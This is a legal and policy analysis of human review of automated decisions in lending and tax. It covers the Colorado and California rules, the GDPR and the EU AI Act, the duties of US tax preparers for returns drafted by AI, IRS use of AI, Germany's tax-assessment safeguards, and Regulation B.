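Colorado's Act gives people a right to *meaningful human review* after an adverse outcome that an automated tool materially influenced. The definition from the Colorado General Assembly is unusually detailed. The business must designate a reviewer with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. That reviewer must also:

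- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in conducting such reviews;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

For a loan, primary evidence would presumably mean bank statements and payslips. A reviewer who reads only an AI agent's summary of these documents, as a credit adjudicator at TD Bank could, would probably fall short.

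A business can show that a reviewer has authority and training with a job description and a certificate. It is harder to prove that the reviewer considered the evidence, though software can record which documents they opened. It is hardest to prove that the reviewer didn't default to the output, because agreeing with a correct score after reviewing it looks the same as accepting it without thought. A regulator would have to look for signs across many cases, such as a reviewer who never disagrees or who decides in seconds.

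The information requirement deals with the same problem that OQ faced. A lender can't tell its reviewer which factors produced a score if the vendor keeps them secret. The CJEU responded by making the company that calculates the score answerable for it. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about the tool's known limitations and to give them the information they need for their disclosures and, where applicable, instructions for human review. Source code, model weights and other trade secrets stay protected.

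Review matters more because Colorado's right to correct data does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores. A borrower can make a lender fix a wrong income figure, but if the figures are right and the score is still unreasonable, she has to ask for a review.

The business owes that review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the Act doesn't define. The right to correct data has no such limit. A lender that earns $40 on a $300 loan might argue that a $50 review is unreasonable, while a mortgage lender would struggle to make that argument. If regulators accept it, the right to review will be weakest for people with small loans, who often have few alternatives.

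### California: enough involvement ends the duties

California's rules apply only where a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations define this as using the tool's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

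This resembles Colorado's definition, but Colorado requires businesses covered by its Act to provide such a reviewer. In California, if a business has such a person make each decision, the automated decision rules don't apply, and the business owes no special notice, opt-out or explanation of the tool. An earlier California draft also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the agency narrowed it in 2025 after businesses objected.

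California also treats human appeal as a remedy. A covered business must normally let people opt out of the automated decision, but it can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a qualified person with the authority to overturn the result.

### The AI Act: overseeing the system

The EU AI Act instead requires people to oversee a high-risk system as a whole. Articles 14 and 26, which will apply from December 2027, divide this oversight between the provider and the deployer.

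Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. A credit-scoring agent that shows a loan officer only a number and an "accept" button could hardly comply.

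Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the provider builds a good screen for reversing scores but the bank sets a quota that leaves staff no time to use it, the bank is at fault for the poor oversight. The Act does not set a maximum caseload, but time to do the job is arguably part of "support".

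Neither article makes a person approve each loan or job application. The Act does require something close to prior approval for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For credit scores, a bank might comply by having a small team that watches the results, investigates odd patterns and can reverse decisions. But the GDPR also applies, and it covers each decision individually. A bank with an excellent oversight team may still be making thousands of solely automated decisions, for which it needs an exception under Article 22.

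### A clerk who confirms 200 scores a day

Suppose a lender's own software scores each loan application and proposes to accept or refuse it. A clerk confirms 200 proposals in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, or one every two minutes and fifteen seconds if she takes no breaks. Her screen shows the applicant's name, the score and the proposal. She has the authority to overrule the software and a button for doing so. She has had an hour's training on using the screen. She doesn't open the bank statements because she doesn't have time.

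California's rules leave out much of a lender's data, so in that row of the table the clerk confirms scores for job candidates instead.

| Rule | Does her confirmation count? | What the business owes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | An exception that permits the decision, with the safeguards that go with it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Probably not | The four safeguards; an exception only if it uses sensitive data |
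| Colorado, SB 26-189 | It doesn't affect whether the Act applies | Notices, correction of data and, where commercially reasonable, a proper review on request |
| California's regulations | No | A notice, information on request, and usually an opt-out or an appeal |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | It doesn't affect whether the Act applies | Competent, trained and supported overseers |

Her authority satisfies one element of every test, and she acts before the decision takes effect, as the ICO requires. But she has too little information to consider all the relevant data, which the European guidelines expect, or to analyse other relevant information, which California requires. An hour on how to use the screen will not have taught her the system's logic and limitations. In Colorado, the lender also couldn't send a refused applicant back to her for review, because she consults no primary evidence.

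The AI Act did not require the lender to get her 200 confirmations. If she is also its only overseer, the lender probably breaches Article 26, and it might do better to have her look for patterns in the refusals.

Suppose the lender gives her 20 borderline files a day to read properly, at 20 minutes each. That takes 400 minutes and leaves 50 for the other 180 files, or about 17 seconds each. Her decisions on the 20 files may well count as human if she has the training. The other 180 remain solely automated, since the data protection rules apply to each decision separately. The lender can defend this arrangement, but it can't truthfully tell all 200 applicants that a person considered their case.

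If an outside agency produces the score and the lender follows it almost automatically, as lenders did with SCHUFA's scores, the agency would need its own exception under the GDPR.

### What a nominal reviewer is worth

The lender pays one salary for the clerk. Reading all 200 files at 20 minutes each would take 4,000 minutes a day, which is work for about nine reviewers. If a law's duties no longer apply when a human is involved, both arrangements exempt the lender unless somebody checks what the reviewers do. A company therefore has a strong reason to hire the clerk and overstate what she does.

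The legal benefit of involving a human varies by law. It is largest under the GDPR, where human involvement can make a forbidden decision lawful. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22, which contains that prohibition. In the UK, a company that makes solely automated decisions once needed an exception, but now it usually has to provide four safeguards instead. It therefore has less reason to overstate human involvement, except when decisions use sensitive data, which the prohibition still covers.

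Under Colorado's law and the AI Act, a company gains much less by pretending that a human is involved in a decision. If a lender dismissed the clerk who reviews its system's decisions, its duties under both laws would stay the same, except that it would have to assign someone to oversee the system.

However, exemptions also reward companies that have people review decisions. A lender with nine experienced credit officers protects applicants better than one that sends out refusals unread, and it seems fair that it should have fewer formalities. Without the exemption, employing the officers brings no legal advantage. If the lender refuses 60 of its 200 daily applicants, one in twenty of those refused asks for a review, and each review takes an hour, then three hours of work a day would satisfy a rule like Colorado's. A lender that followed only its legal incentives could replace the nine officers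 with one part-time reviewer, and the 57 refused applicants who didn't ask for a review would get no human consideration.

Which effect is stronger depends on how often the human review that companies rely on is genuine, and the British evidence is not encouraging. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also found that many employers with automated recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, according to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a company may honestly believe that a clerk's involvement is enough, but applicants are no better protected when a company claims the exemption by mistake than when it does so dishonestly.

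An exemption therefore works best when the company has to prove that it deserves it. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, but usually nobody asks them to until someone complains, and an applicant who believes that a person turned her down has little reason to complain about automation. The presumption in Colorado's interim draft goes further, because it requires the business to produce evidence that its staff reviewed the decision. A lender could rebut the presumption with its credit officers' notes on each file, but the clerk's employer would have only a log of 200 clicks as evidence.

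## Who answers for a tax return that AI has prepared?

In the United States, the taxpayer and any paid preparer who signs a tax return are responsible for its contents, and neither can pass that responsibility to an AI system. A preparer who signs an AI agent's draft unread has the same duties as one who checks every line, but is more likely to have broken them. Lending may differ, because a lender's duties under data protection law may depend on how carefully its clerk reads a file before confirming a score.

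### From the client's papers to the filed return

One of the tax preparation company's clients is a wedding photographer. She uploads her bank statements, her receipts and the forms on which customers reported what they paid her. An AI agent reads them, enters the figures in the tax software and drafts her return.

Federal law generally lets a tax preparer's office prepare a return however it likes. The exception is a return on which the client claims the earned income tax credit, the child tax credit, the American opportunity credit for education or head-of-household status. The preparer must then ask about the client's eligibility, keep a record of the answers and submit a checklist with the return.

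A paid preparer has to sign the return and include a preparer tax identification number (PTIN). The IRS issues these numbers only to individuals, so an AI agent can't have one. If several people worked on the return, the person with primary responsibility for its overall accuracy signs. If an AI agent drafted the whole return, that person is presumably the accountant responsible for reviewing it.

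The client must declare under penalty of perjury that the return is true, correct and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief. If the office files electronically, she usually does this on Form 8879, which also authorises the office to enter her electronic signature. The office must let her see the completed return before she signs, and it can't file the return until it has the signed form. An agent that filed returns as soon as the software reported no errors would break the rules even if every figure was right.

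A US return therefore needs prior approval from the client and the signature of a preparer who is accountable for it. They also know different things. A photographer can see that her return leaves out a wedding she shot in May, which her accountant has never heard of, but she may need the accountant to tell her whether she can deduct a new camera all at once.

### What a mistake costs

The Internal Revenue Code, the main federal tax statute, penalises preparers and taxpayers separately.

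| Who pays | For what | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preparer | Failing to sign, or leaving out the PTIN | $50 per failure, before inflation adjustments |
| Preparer | Skipping the eligibility checks for the credits above or head-of-household status | $500 per failure, before inflation adjustments |
| Preparer | Understating tax through a position without enough legal support | $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is more |
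| Preparer | Understating tax wilfully or recklessly | $5,000 or 75% of the fee, whichever is more |
| Taxpayer | Negligence, or a substantial understatement | 20% of the resulting underpayment |
| Taxpayer | Civil fraud | 75% of the resulting underpayment |
| Taxpayer | Wilfully signing a return she doesn't believe is true | A fine, up to three years in prison, or both |

An accountant who doesn't read the return can still owe the $1,000 penalty, because the penalty also covers positions she reasonably should have known about. It applies to each return. A human assistant who misunderstands a deduction may get it wrong for a handful of clients before someone notices, but an AI agent can repeat the error on every return that involves the deduction. An accountant who signed 200 returns with the error could owe at least $200,000, unless she could show reasonable cause and good faith.

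A preparer may generally rely on what the client tells her without auditing it, but she must ask questions if the information looks wrong or incomplete. That rule assumes she has looked at the information, and it is unclear how it applies when only the AI agent has. An accountant who never opened the receipts can't have noticed that half of them looked like personal purchases, but it would be odd to treat her more leniently than a colleague who saw them and didn't ask.

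### Filing with a chatbot and no preparer

Someone who does her own taxes with a chatbot's help signs the return alone. No preparer risks losing a PTIN or a licence, and the IRS will hold her responsible for the tax, the interest and any penalty.

A taxpayer might argue that the company behind the chatbot is her preparer. The tax code's definition covers anyone who prepares a return for compensation, including a company, but excludes those who provide only typing, copying or "other mechanical assistance". A company that sells a general chatbot can say that it sold a writing tool. That argument is weaker if the company advertises the product for taxes and the product chooses the deductions. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the seller of a website that filled in bankruptcy forms was a "bankruptcy petition preparer", partly because the software chose which legal exemptions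 to claim. The case concerned a different statute, so it is only an analogy.

If a taxpayer who pays tax at 22% deducts $10,000 because a chatbot wrongly told her she could, she owes $2,200 more in tax, plus interest. A negligence penalty would add $440. She owes the $2,200 even if she relied on AI, but she can avoid the penalty if she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith.

Taxpayers often meet that standard by showing that they followed professional advice. Under the test in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000), the adviser must have been a competent professional, and the taxpayer must have supplied the necessary and accurate information and relied on the advice in good faith. A chatbot does not meet the first requirement. Treasury regulations also define advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person" other than the taxpayer, so a chatbot's answer probably does not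 count as advice.

A taxpayer can still point to the circumstances as a whole to contest a penalty, including her experience and her effort to get the tax right. The Tax Court has mostly considered this defense in cases involving ordinary tax software. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), it upheld a penalty and noted that such software is only as good as what the user enters. In *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), which isn't binding precedent, it excused a taxpayer who had made a single data-entry error. An AI mistake is therefore probably easiest to excuse when it resembles a data-entry error, and hardest when the chatbot got the law wrong and nobody checked. A taxpayer who saved the conversation, opened the official instructions and honestly misread them also has a fair case.

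Even taxpayers who rely on the IRS's own chatbots have limited protection from penalties. *IRS chatbot results may be wrong* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the chatbots' incorrect answers could lead people to file incorrect returns. The Internal Revenue Code cancels penalties that result from wrong written advice by an IRS "officer or employee", and a chatbot is neither. A taxpayer who followed a chatbot's answer would have a sympathetic argument for reasonable cause, but not an automatic waiver.

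People who file for themselves have always been responsible for errors on their returns. Chatbots now give them personal advice, such as whether a photographer can deduct her camera, that they used to get mainly from someone who then had to sign the return. Sellers of established tax software often promise to pay penalties caused by its calculation errors, but such a promise doesn't usually cover bad advice about what to enter.

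### Whom Circular 230 binds

Many professional preparers have further duties under Circular 230, the Treasury's rules of conduct for people who practise before the IRS. The IRS's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists the practitioners covered as attorneys, certified public accountants, enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) and two smaller groups that deal with retirement plans. A practitioner who breaks the rules can face censure, suspension, disbarment from practice or a monetary penalty.

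The Circular doesn't bind everyone who prepares returns for money. In *Loving v. IRS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that merely preparing returns isn't practice before the Treasury, so the IRS couldn't regulate preparers on that basis. An uncredentialed preparer becomes subject to the rules of conduct by joining the voluntary Annual Filing Season Program. In return, she may represent clients in audits of returns she prepared and signed.

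Other uncredentialed preparers still need a PTIN, must sign the returns they prepare and are subject to the penalties in the Code. Some states, including California and Oregon, also register or license them. But the federal guidance on AI in tax practice interprets Circular 230, so it doesn't directly apply to a seasonal preparer who signs whatever an AI agent drafts. This is strange, because such a preparer is probably less able than an accountant to spot the agent's mistakes.

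*Loving* may also limit what the IRS can require of accountants. In *Ridgely v. Lew* (2014), a federal trial court followed *Loving* and struck down the Circular's limit on contingent fees for preparing ordinary refund claims. An accountant who only prepares returns might try the same argument against discipline over AI, but this would be risky because it is unclear where the limit lies.

### Alert 2026-19, duty by duty

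The Office of Professional Responsibility issued the guidance, Alert 2026-19, on 24 June 2026. The alert explains how existing duties apply to generative AI and creates no new ones. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints it in full. The IRS plans to merge the Office of Professional Responsibility with the office that administers PTINs, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*.

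Diligence requires practitioners to thoroughly review everything AI has written before it goes to a client or the IRS, and to verify the facts, citations and calculations. The law on signatures requires less. A practitioner who signs after reading only the lines a second agent flagged will struggle to call that a thorough review. The Alert cites a report Deloitte Australia wrote for the Australian government, which contained an invented quotation from a judge and references to reports that don't exist. Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

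To be competent, practitioners must understand how their AI tools work, where they fail and whether the output is suitable for use before the IRS. Colorado requires similar knowledge of someone who reviews a refused loan. The Alert sets no syllabus or hours of training, so each firm has to judge when an accountant knows enough about an agent to supervise it.

The people who run a tax practice must take reasonable steps to ensure that it has adequate procedures and that staff follow them. The Alert expects firms using AI to train staff, set rules for handling data, monitor accuracy, vet outside tools and document all of this. Discipline for failing in this duty requires a pattern of violations and at least recklessness or gross incompetence by the person in charge. Still, responsibility extends beyond the junior accountant who signed the return to the partner who bought the AI agent and set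 the deadlines.

Written advice must rest on reasonable assumptions and the relevant facts. Practitioners have to check AI's sources independently and treat its text as a starting point. The Alert adds that relying on a system may be unreasonable if its logic is opaque. A more workable reading than the literal one is that an accountant may use a model to find a ruling if she then reads the ruling and bases her advice on it. Read literally, the Alert would rule out every large language model, since nobody can fully trace how one arrives at an answer.

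Preparers may not disclose or use tax return information without authority, and the Alert tells them to use only secure, enterprise-approved AI. Even a client's name counts as tax return information if she gave it for the preparation of her return, under the regulation quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*. The civil penalty is normally $250 per disclosure, up to $10,000 a year, and a knowing or reckless disclosure is a crime. The civil and criminal provisions apply to all paid preparers, whether or not the Circular binds them.

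Client consent becomes more important as agents improve. Treasury regulations let a preparer share a client's information with another preparer or service provider in the United States without her consent, but only if the recipient makes no "substantive determinations" about her tax. Copying figures from a receipt is clearly allowed. A vendor whose agent decides whether a camera is deductible is arguably applying the law, which would count as a substantive determination, so the preparer should get the client's written consent before sending her papers to that vendor.

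The Alert also says firms should pass savings from AI on to clients, and it warns against billing for time that nobody spent. That warning would apply to billing for the 165 hours that the senior accountant in the Crete pilot saved.

### How often the models are right

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could calculate a federal tax return. Four models were each given 51 fairly simple cases about invented taxpayers, with all the necessary information in an orderly form. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every checked line right in 32% of the returns, or 52% if errors of up to $5 per line were allowed.

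Some of the mistakes were tiny. For a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income, one model applied the tax rates correctly and got $2,789. The IRS requires people with incomes below $100,000 to look the tax up in a printed table, which gives $2,792. Other mistakes were about who qualifies for the child tax credit or the earned income tax credit, and an early error often carried into the lines below it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81% of lines right, but a return can have most of its lines right and still be wrong overall.

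The researchers work for Column Tax, which sells conventional tax software, so their conclusion that such software is still necessary suits their employer. But they published the cases and the code, and the scoring requires little judgment.

Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, tested newer models on these cases, updated for the 2025 tax year. OpenAI's GPT-6 got 38% of the returns exactly right unaided and 66% with web search. That is a modest gain, given how much models improved at mathematics that year.

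When GPT-6 instead wrote a program to do the calculation, the program got every TaxCalcBench return right. The researchers split each tax form into its individual lines and had the model write a small function for every line that needed calculating, following the official instructions. They ran the program on completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, and compared the results line by line. Whenever a line was wrong, the model rewrote that line's function. They then froze the program before testing it on the TaxCalcBench returns, which it had never encountered.

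Most of GPT-6's improvement came from writing a program, since its first program already scored 95%. Testing mattered more for other models. The first program from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.5%, below the 64% the model itself scored with web search. Line-by-line repair raised the program's score to 85%, and a more general form of debugging raised it to 95%.

The perfect score calls for some caution because the test returns used only about 73% of the branches in the tax rules, the points where the calculation depends on something like age or filing status. A program could have an error in the untested branches and still score 100%. The programs and the models working alone also may not have been tested on exactly the same returns. The paper describes 51 returns, but the percentages fit a set of 50 for the models and 40 for the programs.

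The researchers found such errors when they compared 50 lines of the Opus program with a reference version. They proved 43 identical in effect. Opus had made mistakes in six of the other seven. In one, the program looked for the spouse's date of birth under a label that lacked a colon, so it never gave a Virginia couple the exemption for a spouse over 65. In the seventh, the mistake was in the reference version, which used $400,000 for some widowed taxpayers where the instructions specify $200,000.

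### What the reviewer should check

An accountant should first find out whether a language model or a tested program calculates the totals. If a language model does, somebody has to recalculate the return, most easily by entering the figures in ordinary tax software. If a tested program does, checking the sums by hand is mostly a waste of time.

Programs also make mistakes, but these are easier to find by testing the program than by reading returns. When Han and colleagues had an older model, GPT-5.5, write a program for 2024 returns, the program got the refund line wrong, so every return with a refund was wrong. An office can catch such an error before filing season by running a few dozen returns with known answers, and it should repeat the test whenever the rules or the software change. A log of these tests would also help a practitioner show that she verified the calculations, as the Alert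 requires.

She can then spend her time on the facts and the legal positions, which neither study tested. Both started from complete and correct information, and real clients don't supply that. The photographer's return might be calculated perfectly and still be wrong because:

- a customer paid her in cash and she forgot about it;
- she took the camera on holiday and deducted all of it as a business expense;
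- she claimed her spare bedroom as a studio, which the law allows only if she uses the space exclusively for business, and her nephew sleeps there;
- she treated her assistant as a contractor when he is legally an employee.

The IRS would catch some factual errors on its own, because it receives copies of many income forms and compares them with returns. But it wouldn't learn about the nephew from anything it receives. An accountant is most useful when neither the software nor the IRS has the facts, and she often has to talk to the client to learn them. A plausible figure in an agent's draft can make a line look finished, so she may not realize she needs to ask.

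In a good review, the accountant would therefore look at the client's circumstances and the source documents before the draft. She would ask what changed this year and what is missing. Then she would check the entries that depend on judgement and make sure each large figure comes from the right document. This takes longer than reading the agent's list of flagged items, but much less time than preparing the return from scratch.

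### Human review inside the IRS

The IRS also uses AI, including to select returns for audit and answer taxpayers' questions, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GAO reports that the agency had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022.

In February 2026 the IRS (2026) added section 10.24.1, on AI, to its internal manual. Employees may not use generative AI output in government business unless a person has directly reviewed it for accuracy, and they can be dismissed for breaking this rule. They also may not use generative AI to make binding determinations on taxpayers' rights without proper oversight. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* describes how this works in audits, where AI drafts a report and the auditor reviews and finalises it.

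The manual treats audit selection differently, presuming that AI is high-impact if it "informs or influences" whether the IRS audits a taxpayer or which parts of a return it examines. High-impact systems need testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. The responsible official can rebut the presumption by showing that the output isn't a principal basis for the decision. The official has to document the reasons, and an internal board makes the final determination. The manual doesn't require a person to approve each selection.

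The IRS has been slow to document its compliance. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found testing documents for only one of five AI uses (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). IRS managers said they had checked the data but hadn't prioritized documenting the checks. The agency promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026.

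A newer project moves AI closer to decisions about individual taxpayers. On 13 November, Bracken (2026) reported in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* that the IRS is piloting an agent for suspected fraud. Older machine-learning models already flag unusual returns, and the IRS compares those returns with other data to find likely identity theft. The agent would then read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee to decide. Jim Clifford, the IRS official in charge of return integrity, said that a human would always make the judgements. He gave no date for deployment.

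Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) imagines a taxpayer who answers an identity check with a letter, a lease, a utility bill and a note from her employer. The agent summarizes these as "address documents provided", and an IRS employee keeps her refund on hold. She can't find out whether the employee saw the note. Bracken's report leaves open the most important detail, whether employees will get the original pages. Employees who get only the summary would depend on the agent as much as a TD Bank adjudicator who doesn't open the documents. The IRS could largely solve this by showing the pages beside the summary and requiring the employee to open them before refusing.

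Employees might not have time to read them. Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that the IRS cut more than a quarter of its staff last year, and that its headcount has barely changed since, despite more than 4,000 hires.

A much older US law also requires an IRS employee's supervisor to approve most tax penalties in writing, but it exempts penalties "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied the exception to a 20% penalty that a computer program had imposed with no employee involved. A program can therefore penalize a taxpayer without anyone's approval. Congress probably had simple arithmetic in mind when it wrote the exception in 1998, and the exception is poorly suited to software that can weigh a taxpayer's explanation.

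The United Kingdom removed a similar obstacle with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC, the tax authority, use a computer for a list of tasks that earlier laws gave to officers. Some taxpayers had argued that notices and penalties were invalid because a computer had issued them when the law required an officer to do so.

### Germany: a field that summons an official

Germany's Fiscal Code allows tax assessments with no human involvement but gives taxpayers a simple way to ask for an official. Under section 155(4), a tax office may assess a return entirely by machine, using the return and other data it holds, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Section 150(7) requires any return that might be assessed this way to include a field where taxpayers can state anything they think calls for an official. Filling in that field counts as such a reason under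 section 155(4).

The taxpayer can therefore have a person look at her return before the decision, without having to prove that the machine would have made a mistake. This is an advantage over review on request, which helps her only after she has received a wrong result and noticed it. She can still seek such a review, normally by objecting to the assessment within a month. The field is also a good example of the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires in a national law of this kind.

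It works only for people who know that their case is unusual. For everyone else, section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires the automated systems that select risky returns to also send officials a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases. Random selection can reveal errors that the taxpayer did not suspect and the software did not flag. A tax office that reviewed only flagged returns would miss these errors, as would an accounting firm that reads only what its AI agent flags.

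AI agents that prepare German returns could weaken the safeguard in two ways. If an agent always leaves the field empty, the taxpayer unknowingly loses her chance to reach an official. If agents always fill it in as a precaution, officials will receive many returns with nothing unusual about them, and people who need help will wait longer. An agent should instead ask the taxpayer whether anything unusual happened that year, and enter her answer only if she wants an official to read it.

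## Must a person decide a loan application?

US federal law does not require a person to be involved in a lending decision. A lender may let software refuse applicants if the lender gives them the true reasons and does not discriminate. In the European Union, a lender needs an exception under data protection law before software can refuse anyone without human involvement, and most people who apply for consumer credit can ask for a person to review the decision. This review usually happens after the refusal, whereas a German taxpayer can bring in an official before her tax is assessed.

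### Reasons in place of a reviewer

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under section 1002.9, a lender must tell an applicant the result within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give her an adverse action notice with either the specific reasons or a statement that she has 60 days to ask for them.

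The official interpretation of that section, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car was one, the notice must list it. But the lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she moved too recently. The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons, though it thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

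A lender therefore can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if nobody can work out the true reasons for its decisions. The reasons in the lender's notice would be guesses, and the rules make no exception for complicated software. The lender could still use such a model to approve people, because the lender doesn't have to give reasons for an approval.

Adding an employee doesn't get the lender out of this. The CFPB's comments cover lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement:

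- If the score alone leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score.
- If the applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed.
- If the score falls in a grey band and an employee refuses her after reading the file, the reasons must come from both.

A loan officer who turns down a borderline applicant still has to know which factors counted against the applicant in the model. A clerk who confirms 200 scores a day is in a worse position, because she has no reasons of her own to add.

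Lenders with complex models usually estimate how much each input contributed to a score. Estimation methods can rank the inputs differently, so a lender needs some evidence that its method describes the model accurately. A simple check is to change the supposed reason and see whether the score changes. If the notice gives an applicant's debts as the reason, and halving her debts in the model doesn't change her score, the notice is probably wrong.

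An AI agent can also make the stated reason for refusing a loan false before the scoring model runs, however well that model works. A lender may refuse an application as incomplete only if it lacks enough information to decide and the applicant could have supplied it. If an agent overlooks the second page of a payslip and marks the application incomplete, that reason would be untrue because the applicant did supply the information.

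The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second set of disclosures when a refusal rests even partly on a credit report. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements on users of consumer reports*, the lender must notify the applicant, disclose the credit score it used, and name the agency that supplied the report. She can get a free copy from that agency and demand that it correct any errors. The lender must still give the reasons required by Regulation B, so it has to tell her what in the report was the problem, not only that it used the report.

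### The withdrawn circulars on AI

The CFPB used to have guidance on this subject. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), its 2022 circular ruled out "black box" models that keep a lender from identifying its specific reasons for a decision. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender could rely on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms only if the reasons it ticked were specific and were its principal reasons. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have had to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

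Lenders' lawyers disliked the second circular. Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law*, argued that the circular departed from existing rules and created uncertainty instead of resolving it. The regulation's appendix gives their argument some support, because it treats proper use of its sample forms as compliance.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the agency gave general reasons, mainly that it wants to issue less guidance and do less enforcement. It didn't criticise either circular and said the withdrawals were not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations did not change.

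The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its official interpretation, so a lender that can't explain its model's refusals is still breaking the rule. A lender that gives a true but vague reason is probably safer than it was in 2024, because the argument for requiring more detail rested largely on the 2023 circular. The CFPB is less likely to take action against either lender, since it has cut its enforcement to what statutes require. Applicants can still sue, and other regulators can still act.

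### A narrower ban on discrimination

The other half of the American approach changed in 2026. Until July, Regulation B contained an "effects test", which made lenders liable for the disparate impact of a criterion unless they had a good business reason for using it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the test, on the view that the Act doesn't authorise such liability. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it doesn't change the duty to give reasons.

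The dispute is about how to read the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statute from the 1970s. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the kind of wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed claims based on effects under employment and housing laws. The Court has never decided the question for lending. But the Senate committee behind the 1976 version wrote that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, and regulators read the Act that way for almost fifty years. The CFPB's argument from the text is reasonable, but it is far from certain to win.

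Courts may soon have to decide whether to overturn the rule. NCLC describes one case in the District of Columbia that asks for this. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

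Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to stop testing for disparate impact, because they can still be liable for it under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. A mortgage lender therefore has much the same reason to test its model as before, though a company that makes small personal loans in a state without such a law has less reason to.

Accurate refusal notices don't show whether a model disadvantages a particular group. Suppose a model penalises short employment, and many of the people it refuses are women who recently returned to work after having children. Each woman's notice can accurately give "length of employment" as a reason. Someone has to compare the refusals as a group to see the pattern, then assess whether length of employment predicts repayment well enough to justify using it.

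### What bank supervisors expect

Banks also face expectations about the model itself, rather than the individual applicant. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the potential for harm from decisions based on a model's output. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026; SR 26-2), describes sound practice. In sound practice, a bank tests a model, generally has it validated before first use, and then monitors whether it still predicts well. Experts with enough independence and standing to get the model changed should challenge it.

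The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving", but covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a machine-learning model that predicts default, but not to an AI agent that reads payslips and drafts a credit memo.

The regulators tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the right controls for the excluded tools. Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that the tools remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general, which seems correct. Each bank therefore has to decide how often to test an agent and who should check its work.

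The boundary is awkward when one system feeds the other. If an agent misreads a monthly income of $3,000 as $8,000, even a properly validated scoring model will produce a bad score. Under the guidance, testing a model includes checking the quality of its inputs, so a bank has good reason to check the agent's figures anyway. Validating the model on clean historical data and then running it on unchecked figures from the agent would be a mistake.

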